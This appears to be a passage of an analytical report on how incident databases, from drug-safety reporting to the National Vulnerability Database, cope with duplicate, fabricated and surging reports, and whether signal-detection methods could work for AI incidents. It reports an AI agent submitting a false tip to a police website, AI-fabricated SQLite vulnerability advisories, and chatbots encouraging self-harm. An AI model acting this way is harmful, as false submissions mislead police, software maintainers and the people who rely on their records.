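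### Reports drafted from health records

The Swiss hospitals found unreported reactions by searching diagnosis codes afterwards. Software can also prompt the doctor at the time. *MIHARI project, a preceding study of MID-NET, adverse event detection database* describes an early American test, the ASTER project (Adverse Spontaneous Triggered Event Reporting). When a doctor stopped a patient's drug, the electronic health record displayed a few short questions about whether a side effect was the reason. If it was, the software added data from the record and delivered a report to the FDA about 20 minutes later.

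The doctor's part of each report took about 60 seconds, compared with 34 minutes for a faxed report. Of the participating doctors, 91% had reported no drug reactions in the previous year. Every report included the patient's height or weight and laboratory results, which would help a reviewer judge a suspected liver injury. About 20% of the reports described serious reactions, so most of the extra reports described milder ones. Doctors who agree to test a reporting tool may also be keener than most to report reactions.

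The choice of trigger determines which reactions such a system can find. If the woman with jaundice had finished her antibiotics before her skin turned yellow, her doctor would have had no prescription to stop, and the questions would never have appeared.

ESP:VAERS, a similar system for vaccines, looked for new diagnoses, abnormal laboratory results and new allergies after a vaccination. It sent the clinician a message with a partly completed report to confirm or reject. If the clinician didn't reply, the system automatically reported the most probable reactions. *Advanced Clinical Decision Support for Vaccine Adverse Event Detection and Reporting* (Baker, Kaelber and colleagues, 2015) describes a test of the system in an Ohio hospital network.

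Over eight months, the network gave 91,622 vaccinations and the system sent clinicians 1,385 messages. They opened 94% of the messages but answered only 209 (15%), and confirmed 16 reactions. The system reported another 16 automatically. The odds that a vaccination led to a report were about 30 times higher than before (95% confidence interval roughly 10 to 96). Still, there were only 32 reports in total, and clinicians received more than 40 messages for each one. They might stop opening the messages if a hospital ran the system for years.

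Software that searches health records can find far more harm than staff report, even if it doesn't submit reports itself. *Active monitoring of antifungal adverse events in hospitalized patients* used 21 triggers to find possible side effects of antifungal drugs. The triggers found adverse events at a rate of 28.75%, compared with 0.77% through the hospital's voluntary reporting. Someone still has to decide which of those events a regulator needs to know about, because sending all of them would make the unusual ones hard to find.

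### Reports from law firms and patient programmes

Tippett and Chen found that lawyers' advertisements may have little effect on how many reports other people send, but lawyers also file reports themselves. The clearest example is isotretinoin, an acne drug that thousands of patients blamed in lawsuits for inflammatory bowel disease. Stobaugh, Deepak and Ehrenpreis (2013) examined the FDA's reports in *Alleged Isotretinoin-Associated Inflammatory Bowel Disease*.

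| Who reported bowel disease with isotretinoin | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | 1,944 | 87.8% |
| Consumers | 158 | 7.1% |
| Physicians | 112 | 5.1% |

Attorneys sent only 3.6% of the reports on drug reactions in general. Including the attorneys' reports would have made the count about eight times as high. Later studies comparing users of the drug with non-users have mostly found no increase in risk, so the bulk reports in this case probably added more noise than useful warning.

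A lawyer's report can still be accurate. The client may have a real illness and a full set of medical records, and a firm with many similar clients could spot a pattern that separate doctors would miss. But the firm selects clients who took a particular drug and developed a particular illness, so its files can't show whether the two occur together unusually often.

Patient support programmes cause a different kind of selection. Drug companies run them to help people pay for a medicine, inject it correctly or keep taking it. Staff telephone patients regularly, and the company must assess any possible side effect a patient mentions. Staff may learn that a patient has died but be unable to find out why. If the patient had cancer, the death may have nothing to do with the drug, but it can still become a report with a serious outcome and almost no clinical detail.

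A programme in which a manufacturer telephones every patient can be valuable if its staff ask good follow-up questions, because the company knows how many patients it contacts and can estimate a rate. That advantage disappears if the reports enter a general database without a label, because an analyst will compare the drug with others whose manufacturers wait for complaints.

### Language models in case processing

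A company that receives a report has to decide whether it is valid and urgent, enter and check the data, assess the medical question and send the case to regulators. Language models can help with several of these steps, but the consequences of an error depend on the step. A clumsy translation may take a reviewer ten minutes to sort out, while a program that wrongly discards a report of a death could delay a warning.

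In *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance: Ready for Prime Time?* (2022), Robert Ball and Gerald Dal Pan of the FDA concluded that AI was useful for parts of case processing but still needed a person to ensure good quality. They also wanted large public training sets, a precise description of how experts assess a case, and ways to check the quality of work that people and programs do together.

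A result from the following year supports their caution. BioDEX tested how well models could turn medical articles into structured safety reports, using F1, a score that is high only when both precision and recall are high. The best model scored 62.3%, against an estimated 72.0% for people. Newer models may well do better. The human score suggests that a program could match human staff and still disagree with the filed report on many details.

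The fullest current guidance is *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance*, from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS). CIOMS brought together regulators, companies and academics to produce it, and the final version was published on 4 December 2025. It sets out seven principles rather than detailed technical rules, which would soon be out of date. Organisations should match their checks to the risk, keep people in charge, test AI systems realistically, be open about how they use them, protect patients' privacy, treat different groups fairly and decide who answers for the results.

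Under the risk-based approach, an organisation first considers how much harm a wrong output could cause and whether a person will check the output. CIOMS distinguishes a "human in the loop", who reaches the decision together with the program, from a "human on the loop", who checks the result after the program decides.

Suppose a program processes 1,000 reports and loses the drug's start date in 30 of them. A reviewer who reads every report could restore all 30. A reviewer who reads a random 100 would find only about 3, but would learn that the error rate is roughly 3%. Sampling may be enough for a field such as the reporter's job title, but it would be a poor way to check whether a report describes a death.

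Under the guidance's testing requirements, a test should include the kinds of reports, patients, medicines and reactions that the program will encounter in practice, and the developer should show examples of wrong outputs as well as overall scores. For rare targets such as duplicates, testers may have to add positive examples. If they do, they should take special care to check that the results hold in normal use.

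Human reviewers can also defer to a program even when their job is to check it. In the OWASP study, a reviewer who disagreed with three models often adopted their answer after seeing it. A drug company could test its reviewers for the same tendency by planting known errors in the program's output and counting how many they catch.

### How the National Vulnerability Database fell behind

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) is an example of a database that received reports faster than people could process them. It copies each new CVE record within about an hour of publication, and contractors then enrich the record. The contractors generally kept up until early 2024.

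In February 2024 their contract lapsed, and enrichment almost stopped. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the database, had known for two years that it would need a new contractor, according to Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database*. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had also stopped contributing money. NIST signed a new contract in May and promised to clear the backlog by the end of September.

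That promise was never realistic, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). NIST would have needed to process about 6,200 records a month, but it had never processed more than 5,000. The inspectors estimated that it could process 5,300 a month even if every analyst were trained and worked only on enrichment. The backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

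NIST (2026) gives the volume of submissions as the reason for its next step. CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell further behind. In the first quarter of 2026, submissions were almost a third higher than a year earlier. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST's Harold Booth told a conference in April (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

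Since 15 April 2026, NIST has routinely enriched only priority records. SecurityWeek (2026) lists three groups:

- flaws in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, which NIST aims to handle within a day
- flaws in software that federal agencies use
- flaws in software that a 2021 executive order defines as critical

All other records still appear in the database, but with the label "Lowest Priority". NIST moved the backlog of records published before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the submitter had supplied one, and it now re-examines a changed record only if it knows the change affects the enrichment. Users can ask for an exception by email. An analyst who studies AI software can't assume that product fields are missing at random, because obscure or experimental tools are less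 likely to be enriched than products a government department has bought.

The Office of Inspector General and NIST emphasise different causes, and the figures support both. The lapsed contract explains why the backlog began so suddenly, and volume helps explain why it kept growing after the new analysts finished training in November 2024. The Office of Inspector General also found avoidable waste. CISA began its own enrichment in May 2024, but NIST didn't use the data until March 2025 because its system could not show which agency had done the work.

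The inspectors also questioned the severity scores. When they scored vulnerabilities independently, their scores were consistent only 12% of the time. NIST replied that its own analysts train for several months and double-check every score. The inspectors' result is therefore weak evidence of how often trained staff disagree, although Wunder and colleagues also found inconsistent ratings among CVSS users.

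### How much of the surge comes from AI

In its statement, NIST does not attribute any of the 263% rise to AI. For most of that period, AI tools were not yet finding flaws in large numbers, so they cannot account for the whole increase.

The evidence for 2026 is stronger. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. At its record 2025 pace of about 3,500 records a month, NIST could have enriched only about a third of August's total. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover flaws and what kinds they discover. These findings don't establish what share of the roughly 5,700 extra monthly disclosures came from AI.

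Many of the new findings matter, so a database that dismissed the surge as junk would miss real danger. Using Google's figures, Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that half of the vulnerabilities AI discovered could let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. Attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

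The number of CVEs for 2026 had passed 100,000 by 18 November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). In May the inspectors had projected only that it would exceed 60,000. In August NIST asked the public how it should modernise the National Vulnerability Database for AI-powered research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). In reply, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* proposes four structural changes to the whole CVE system. The US government has also announced Gold Eagle, an AI-powered clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. Experts told Geller (2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*) that the government's promises were overblown, but that the programme could help organisations decide which vulnerabilities to fix first.

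### Fifty-four invented vulnerabilities

In late July 2026, a new account on the code-sharing site GitHub published a batch of security advisories, many of them about SQLite, a widely used database program. Several soon received CVE numbers. Afek Berger, a researcher at the security company JFrog, checked six of them against the software and found that none described a real flaw (*SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, 2026).

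Anyone who opened the code could easily see the errors. One advisory attributed the flaw to a function that did not yet exist in the version it named. Another cited lines 3,555 and 3,575 of a file with 2,706 lines. A third described a fix in a newer version, but the file had not changed between the two versions. Berger also ran the sample attacks from the advisories, and none crashed the program.

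A wider check of 55 advisories from the same account found that 54 were fabricated and one described a real bug with unverified details. An AI-text detector also flagged the advisories, but such detectors make mistakes, and a missing function is much better evidence of fabrication.

The six records nevertheless carried severity scores from 7.5 to 9.8 out of 10, and CISA had agreed with the critical ratings when it enriched the records. The software company Red Hat first scored one of the flaws 10.0 and then lowered it to 7.6, even though the flaw didn't exist. Enrichment made the records look more credible, although no one had tested the claims.

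MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE list for CISA, rejected the batch on 31 July. *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026) explains that most organisations that assign CVE numbers for other people's software trust the requester to have checked the facts, because they often lack the money, software or information to reproduce a flaw themselves.

Other databases copy new records within an hour, so even a quick rejection comes late. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, considers AI coding agents the most likely victims. An agent told to fix every critical flaw might fail to find the nonexistent function and change working code instead. Clean-up can also remove valid records. MITRE seems to have rejected the whole batch, and if that included the one real bug, that bug lost its CVE number along with the 54 fake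 ones.

### What the curl project measured

The best record of how AI-written reports have changed comes from curl, a widely used free program for transferring data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published the results for years. In spring 2025, he wrote that curl had received 520 reports of security flaws in six years of paying for them. Of these, 78 (15%) were real vulnerabilities, 104 (20%) were ordinary bugs, and 11 were labeled "AI slop".

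Junk reports increased so much during 2025 that the project ended the payments on 1 February 2026. It returned to the reporting platform HackerOne in March. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were then arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and nearly all involved AI, but the share describing real vulnerabilities was back to 15–16%, its level before the junk reports increased.

Better tools are probably the main reason curl's reports improved, though ending the payments might also have driven away people who were guessing for money. Asked what curl had done to raise the quality, Stenberg replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed" (bagder, 2026). More than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend. His poll was informal, but those projects had not all stopped paying for reports in the same month, so an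 end to payments probably doesn't explain the shared trend.

Even if the success rate stays constant, maintainers' workload grows with the number of reports. Stenberg, quoted in Willison (2026), said that by May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. At one report a day and a success rate of 15%, a handful of maintainers would have to read 365 reports a year to find about 55 vulnerabilities. In June, an outside engineer, apparently using OpenAI's models, spent a week on the code and found 22 issues. As of Stenberg's email of 12 June 2026, curl had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability.

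The project then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. The maintainers recovered and did not need to assign any emergency CVE numbers. The pause may still have been risky, because an attacker could have exploited a flaw that nobody was able to report.

A scan by Anthropic in November gave the most detailed results. *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the company's automated service sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, each with a program to reproduce the problem, and that the maintainers judged every one.

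| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The scanner's precision was 91% for faults in the code and 11% for vulnerabilities. The second figure was low partly because curl had recently raised its standard for the lowest severity level. The one completely wrong report included a fix that would have created the reported weakness.

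The same service had earlier found one of curl's worst flaws in years, which in rare conditions could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. Stenberg now argues on his blog that maintainers can't ignore AI-written reports, and says fabricated ones have almost disappeared since spring. The SQLite case came months later, so the improvement did not extend across the whole system. Careful researchers may send their findings to curl while other people submit fabrications through a public form.

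Since 26 October, curl has required people to submit low- and medium-severity reports in public, where volunteers can help assess them. Only high and critical reports stay private. Stenberg sees little risk that someone will post a serious flaw publicly by mistake, because researchers almost never understate the problems they report. The change gives attackers slightly more time to exploit minor flaws.

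### News collectors and AI agents as reporters

The main source of automated reports in AI incident databases is software that processes news articles. The OECD's monitor can cover far more articles than volunteers can, but it sometimes records one story as several incidents. It also has no information beyond the article, so an invented story on a news site could enter the monitor much as the invented flaws entered the CVE list. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

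AI agents can now also submit reports themselves, even when no one wants them to. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The tip was marked as spam. Detecting and reporting the incident took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

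The case shows why a database needs to record how a submission was made. The tip contained no true information about a murder, but it was evidence of an AI failure, which might have been lost if the police had deleted it. An incident database could receive a similar submission, for example from an agent that had misinterpreted a test or was trying to finish a form. The database would have to reject the claimed event, keep the submission, and perhaps open a record about the agent.

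Agents could also help to produce useful reports. Public records of agent failures almost never include the activity log, the system version or the permissions, but the agent's own software may have all three. A tool like ASTER could detect that a user had reversed an agent's action, ask the user whether the action had caused harm, and draft a report with the log attached. The user would still need to confirm the report and remove private information. No incident database seems to have tested such a tool.

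### Which intake checks have measured results

Most safeguards against bad reports are reasonable, but few have been tested on their own.

| Safeguard | Example | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Label the source | Type of reporter in FDA data | Revealed that attorneys sent 88% of one drug's bowel disease reports |
| Ask a person to confirm | ESP:VAERS | 16 confirmed reactions from 1,385 messages |
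| Require evidence | Reproduction programs in the curl scan | 41 of 45 findings were real faults, and 5 were vulnerabilities |
| Use separate queues | curl's public and private channels | None yet |
| Make submitters accountable | Developers assign CVE numbers for their own software | No comparison with other assigners |
| Sort by risk | NVD priority list | Before the 2026 policy, 34% of 226 known exploited flaws waited more than one weekday |

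A source label takes little effort to add and lets each analyst decide what to exclude, but it is less useful as a reason to reject a report. A rule against AI-written submissions would have removed both the fabricated SQLite reports and the report of a serious flaw that Anthropic's scanner found in curl.

Evidence requirements work best where someone can run a test. Berger's checks, such as looking up the named function, would have stopped the SQLite advisories before they received numbers. But a working demonstration proves only that a fault exists, and most of the reproducible faults in the curl scan had no security importance. Incident databases have no equivalent test. The Agent Incident Registry requires curators to find a supporting page and quote it. This rule would exclude an event with no source, but not a published story that a journalist or a machine had invented.

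Accountability can mean verifying the submitter's identity or letting the affected developer decide whether to accept a report. MITRE's public form does not verify identity, according to Berger, so someone who fabricates reports can start again under a new name. Since curl gained the right to assign its own CVE numbers, outsiders can no longer easily list imaginary flaws in it. But developers may want to reject embarrassing reports about their own products. The CVE programme therefore allows appeals, which Stenberg gives as the reason curl can't simply dismiss every minor vulnerability. An AI company with similar control over incident reports would have a stronger motive to reject them, because an incident can lead to a lawsuit.

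Sorting reports by risk determines which errors people find first, but it doesn't make the reports more accurate. It also depends on information that may be wrong. If a queue puts the highest severity scores first and submitters can propose their own scores, an invented critical flaw will go ahead of a real moderate one. The NVD's first priority group avoids this problem because it includes only flaws for which someone has evidence of an actual attack.

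None of these results shows how many genuine reports a safeguard rejects. A database's operators could estimate this by keeping rejected submissions and having an editor investigate a random 100 each year. If 4 of the 100 were genuine and the database had rejected 5,000 in total, roughly 200 of those would have been genuine, with a plausible range from about 50 to 500.

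## What bad records do to counts, trends and warning signals

De's (2018) training slides, *FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard*, include an example of a doctor who sees many reports about a medicine and concludes that it is risky to prescribe. De says this is not an informed decision. A medicine that ten million people take will usually collect more reports than one that ten thousand take, even if it is safer. The count also depends on lawsuits, press coverage and how long the product has been on sale. The FDA therefore warns users of its public dashboard not to use the reports to estimate how often a reaction occurs.

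Dividing the number of reports about a product by its sales wouldn't give a reliable rate, because nobody knows what share of reactions people reported. Regulators instead check whether a particular harm makes up a larger share of the reports about one product than of the reports about all other products.

### The proportional reporting ratio

The comparison needs a two-by-two table. Suppose a database holds 100 reports about one product, 5 of which describe harm X, and 10,000 reports about all other products, 200 of which describe X.

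| | Harm X | Other harms | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product | a = 5 | b = 95 | 100 |
| All other products | c = 200 | d = 9,800 | 10,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the first share divided by the second:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = (5/100) / (200/10,000) = 2.5

Harm X is 2.5 times as common among the product's reports as among all other reports. We can calculate this ratio without usage figures, because if twice as many people took the product and everything else stayed the same, both a and b would double and the ratio would not change.

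A ratio based on very few reports can be high by chance, so analysts add conditions. *Early signal detection of adverse events following influenza vaccination*, an Australian study, used the common requirements of at least 3 reports of the harm, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-square value of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the table departs from what chance alone would tend to produce, and a value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The example has a chi-square value of about 4.5 and meets all three conditions, so it counts as a signal.

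*Quarterly persistence as a signal prioritization framework in FAERS* (Martínez-Cadena and Garza-Villafuerte, 2026) adds a fourth condition based on a related measure, the reporting odds ratio, (a × d) / (b × c). The lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval must exceed 1. In the example, the ratio is 2.6 and the lower end is 1.04, so the signal narrowly meets this condition.

The choice of thresholds affects the results more than the choice of ratio, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017). Thresholds that are too low will produce more false alarms than staff can investigate, while thresholds that are too high will cause staff to detect real reactions late or miss them. To reduce false alarms, the agency prefers to raise the minimum number of reports rather than the minimum ratio, because a real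 reaction may increase the risk only modestly.

Even strict thresholds leave too many signals to treat as findings. In FAERS data for the first quarter of 2025, Martínez-Cadena and Garza-Villafuerte tested 717,631 product-reaction pairs. After they raised the minimum to ten reports, 49,587 pairs still passed, so most of the work of deciding whether a drug is dangerous comes after this screening.

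### How each fault changes the ratio

If three of the five reports of X concern the same patient, merging them leaves 3 reports of X out of 98, and the ratio falls to (3/98) / (200/10,000), or about 1.5. Chi-square drops from 4.5 to 0.6, and the signal disappears.

Duplicates can also hide a signal, an effect Janiczak and colleagues call more insidious. Extra copies of reports about other products raise the background against which analysts judge the suspect product. Miscoding and publicity can also raise or lower the ratio, as these variations on the example show.

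| Fault | Ratio without the fault | Ratio with the fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case about the product appears three times | (3/98) / (200/10,000) = 1.5 | (5/100) / (200/10,000) = 2.5 | False signal |
| 100 reports of X about other products appear twice | (5/100) / (200/10,000) = 2.5 | (5/100) / (300/10,100) = 1.7 | Hidden signal |
| Coders file two of the product's five X reports under another term | (5/100) / (200/10,000) = 2.5 | (3/100) / (200/10,000) = 1.5 | Hidden signal |
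| Coders file three other reports about the product under X | (2/100) / (200/10,000) = 1.0 | (5/100) / (200/10,000) = 2.5 | False signal |
| A news story links the product to X and brings 10 more reports, 8 of them of X | (2/100) / (200/10,000) = 1.0 | (10/110) / (200/10,000) = 4.5 | False signal |
| A news story about a different harm brings 100 more reports about the product | (5/100) / (200/10,000) = 2.5 | (5/200) / (200/10,000) = 1.25 | Hidden signal |

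In each row the fault affects some reports more than others. A fault that affects every product equally does not change the ratio, but it can change whether the pattern counts as a signal. If coders everywhere misfiled 40% of the X reports, the table would show 3 in 100 against 120 in 10,000. The ratio would still be 2.5, but chi-square would fall to 2.7 and the pattern would no longer count as a signal. If every report in a database appeared twice, the ratios would not change but chi-square would double, so patterns that chance could easily explain would look convincing.

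### How much deduplication changes real signals

Researchers agree that duplicates matter but have rarely measured their effect on signals. *Adverse event profiles of PARP inhibitors*, a commentary on reports about a class of cancer drugs, calls thorough deduplication a prerequisite for every analysis of FAERS. Janiczak and colleagues, who had an unusually well-checked set of duplicates, did not test how removing them would affect signals.

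In the clearest real case, an old one, 28 of 141 reports linking quinine to low platelet counts were duplicates. Kiguba and colleagues cite it as an example of an exaggerated signal. Removing a fifth of the reports of a harm lowers the ratio by roughly a fifth, so a ratio of 2.4 would drop below the threshold of 2, while a ratio of 10 would still be about 8. Duplicates at that level are therefore most misleading when a signal is weak and based on a handful of reports, and such signals might give the earliest warning of a new problem.

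Some researchers avoid duplicates by discarding whole categories of reports. *The Association Between Statin Drugs and Rhabdomyolysis*, a study of cholesterol drugs and severe muscle breakdown, left out every report that came from a published article, mainly because some of these cases appeared between 2 and 10 times. Such reports make up only about 2–3% of the records, so the loss is small overall. But this method removes every copy of a case instead of keeping one, and for a rare reaction the published cases could be among the best evidence.

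Signals also appear and disappear for reasons unrelated to duplicates. Martínez-Cadena and Garza-Villafuerte screened each quarter of 2025 separately and removed drug-event pairs that were uninformative about harm, such as those recording off-label use. Of the 82,565 pairs left, 42% passed in only one quarter and 23% passed in all four. The thresholds cause some of this instability, since a pair with 11 reports in one quarter and 9 in the next would pass and then fail.

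Signals that passed in all four quarters could still have very uneven report counts. Reports of dissociation, a feeling of detachment from oneself, with the antidepressant nasal spray Spravato rose from 97 in the first quarter to 1,104 in the second, then fell to 265 and 260. Dissociation is a well-known effect of the drug. Because the elevenfold jump largely disappeared the next quarter, it looks more like a batch of reports arriving together than a sudden change in the drug's effects.

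### Could the method work on AI incidents?

To apply the ratio to AI, an analyst would replace the medicine with an AI product and the reaction with a type of harm. Nobody seems to have published a proper test of this on a general AI incident database, and there are good reasons to expect poor results at present.

The counts are very small, so one editing decision can remove a warning signal. Suppose a database holds 20 incidents involving one chatbot, 3 of which involve harm X, and 1,000 incidents involving other systems, 40 of which involve X. The ratio is 3.75, and the pair passes all three tests. If an editor then decides that two of the chatbot's three X incidents are the same event, only 2 remain and the pair fails the minimum count. The Australian vaccine researchers tried to get larger samples by combining each week's reports with those from earlier weeks and years. Pooling would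 help with AI too, but a chatbot's behaviour may change several times while the analyst waits for enough incidents.

The AI Incident Database's proposal to file repeats of a failure as variants would make the problem worse. A product that caused the same harm a hundred times could be recorded as one incident and 99 variants, and it would never reach the minimum of three unless the analyst also counted variants.

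Unstable product names leave analysts with no good way to group incidents. Grouping them under a brand such as ChatGPT mixes many models, but if analysts grouped them by version, where records give one, few versions would have three incidents of the same kind.

The comparison group also poses a deeper problem. The European Medicines Agency explains that the method assumes the other reports reflect how often an event happens to patients taking any medicine. This is reasonable for headaches or liver injury, which can follow almost any drug or none. AI systems have no such shared background. A facial recognition system can lead to a wrongful arrest and a music generator can't, so the ratio for facial recognition and wrongful arrest would be very high. That ratio would reflect what the product is for, so an analyst couldn't use it to judge whether the product is worse than its rivals.

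Comparing chatbots only with other chatbots would be more sensible, but the agency warns that analyses within a narrow group can miss a harm the whole group shares. For example, if every chatbot handled suicidal users badly, none would stand out in the comparison.

Selective news coverage would distort even that comparison. Journalists may report on a famous company's chatbot when it gives a silly answer, but on a little-known one only when somebody dies. Deaths would then make up a larger share of the little-known chatbot's recorded incidents, which would trigger a warning signal even if the chatbot were no more dangerous.

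The agency calls a scheme for classifying both events and products a "precondition" for automated screening. An AI database would first need one list of harms that editors apply to every record, with a measured error rate. It would also need product and version fields, a count of repeated events, and a label showing whether each report came from the press, a lawsuit, a company or a user. Then someone would have to test the screening method on problems that investigators have already confirmed. The European guidance advises organisations to run such tests on their own database, because thresholds that work well in one may fail in another.

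### Three factors in every trend

Analysts of AI incidents more often look at trends than at ratios. A rising count can have several causes, which a simple formula separates:

observed count = exposure × harm per unit of use × chance of being recorded

Suppose people use a system a million times in its first year, one use in 10,000 causes harm, and a database records a tenth of the harms. There are 100 harms and 10 records. In the second year, people use an improved version three million times, and one use in 20,000 causes harm. Press interest also grows, so the database records a fifth of the harms. There are now 150 harms and 30 records. The number of records has tripled, although the number of harms has risen by only half and the risk per use has halved.

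A hospital planning for casualties needs to know the total harm, while an engineer checking a safeguard needs to know the harm per use. The number of records shows neither unless the other factors that affect it stay fixed.

Drug regulators also have difficulty interpreting a sudden increase in reports about a medicine. The European Medicines Agency lists innocent explanations, including a product launch, seasonal vaccination, unfounded publicity, patient support programmes and duplicates. It says monitoring such changes could help find a faulty batch or a new pattern of abuse, but notes that little research has tested how well this works.

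### Harmful chatbot conversations in 2024 and 2025

Mengesha and colleagues searched the databases for chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm. They also separately estimated exposure, the number of conversations in which US users sought support from a chatbot about these subjects, and harm, the number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
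|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

By this estimate, chatbots became safer per conversation, but total harm grew because use grew faster than safety improved. The researchers call such a trend "mitigating", and stress that the label describes only a direction and can apply even to a large and growing harm.

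No one counted these conversations directly. The researchers built the figures from a chain of estimates, most of them about ChatGPT.

| Step | Figure | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly ChatGPT users | 140 million in January 2024, about 850 million in December 2025 | Use grew steadily between the dates with known figures |
| Share of users in the US | About 18% | The share stayed the same |
| ChatGPT's share of chatbot use | About 75%, falling to 60% | Web traffic reflects use |
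| Users who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week | 0.15% | The rate was the same in both years and on every platform |
| Undesired replies | 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, 8% from October | OpenAI's results apply to every chatbot |

The last row almost entirely determines the conclusion. The team calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying the number of relevant conversations by the share of undesired replies. Dividing that result by the number of relevant conversations gives an average of those shares. The assumed share was 60% throughout 2024, so harm per conversation had to be 60% that year. The user numbers affect how much weight each month gets, but the improvement comes from OpenAI's assessment of its own models.

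OpenAI published those results in October 2025 for conversations it considered challenging. If models do better in ordinary conversations, as they might, the 60% is too high. OpenAI gave no figures for models older than GPT-4o, so the estimate for early 2024 extends a later result backwards.

Applying OpenAI's results to other companies' chatbots is another weak point. If rivals accounted for 40% of use in 2025 and made no progress, so that 60% of their replies were still undesired, the overall share of undesired replies would be about 44%, not 33%. Chatbots would still have improved, but by roughly a quarter instead of almost a half. As of May 2026, Google had not published comparable figures for Gemini, the second most used chatbot. The average could also hide a worsening problem among teenagers, who feature in most of the publicised suicides and often use companion apps that OpenAI's data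 don't cover.

The researchers assumed that each harm estimate could plausibly be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then ran a simulation with many random values in those ranges. It gave a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating", which would mean that harm per conversation had risen. The 58.6% depends on error ranges that the researchers chose by rough judgment, so it is not a measured probability that chatbots improved. Even by their own method, there is a large chance that the data can't settle the question.

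The team could not classify the trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't disclose how often they try and most failed attempts go unreported. Under the method, analysts make no estimate when the plausible values for a quantity differ by more than a factor of 100. This is more useful than a chart that overstates certainty, because it identifies the data someone would have to collect.

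### Rising totals and the insurers' index

Mengesha and colleagues chart the OECD monitor's monthly total of AI incidents and hazards, which has been rising. Anyone citing this rise as proof that AI is becoming more dangerous would need to remove hazards and duplicates, allow for the apparent change in the OECD's method in late 2024, and find usage figures for the AI systems involved. A quick first check would be to compare the curve with the total number of news articles about AI. If both rose at the same pace, press interest alone could explain the increase.

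The worst incident on record tends to become more serious as the number of recorded incidents grows, even if nothing else changes. Similarly, the highest total in a thousand rolls of three dice will almost certainly be higher than the highest in ten rolls. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report that advises insurers and governments, argues that the worst AI incidents seem to be getting worse. Its examples run from chatbots that invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025 and 2026. The trend may be real, and the report supports it with evidence that AI agents' capabilities are growing faster than their reliability. But to support the claim with incident data, the researchers would need to code severity in the same way for every incident and compare the share of serious ones from year to year.

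In the same report, Trout and colleagues tried to relate AI incidents to AI use by building an index of each, both starting at 1 in 2023.

| | What it combines | Value in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident index | AI Incident Database records, lawsuits, and safety disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic | 3.8 |
| Usage index | Users of ChatGPT and Gemini, ChatGPT messages, text processed by models, and business spending | 19.3 |
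| Incidents relative to usage | | 0.20 |

Incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew more than fourfold, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80% in two years. To check whether any one source was responsible, the researchers removed the sources one or two at a time. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 combinations. The exception was the combination with only company disclosures, which had little data for 2023.

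They also cleaned their records with some care. For example, they found four lawsuits that the litigation database had listed twice and left out a mass deletion of shared links at OpenAI that would have made up over 80% of one series for 2024.

Removing sources can show whether one of them drives the result, but it can't correct a bias that most of them share. The ratio of recorded harm to use equals harm per use multiplied by the chance that harm is recorded. If that chance fell by 80% while the systems stayed equally dangerous, the ratio would fall by 80% too. Trout and colleagues themselves suspect that growing under-reporting strongly affects the AI Incident Database, because journalists lose interest in failures that have become routine. The database's two editors also can't enter nineteen times as many incidents as before, so its count was bound to fall behind usage.

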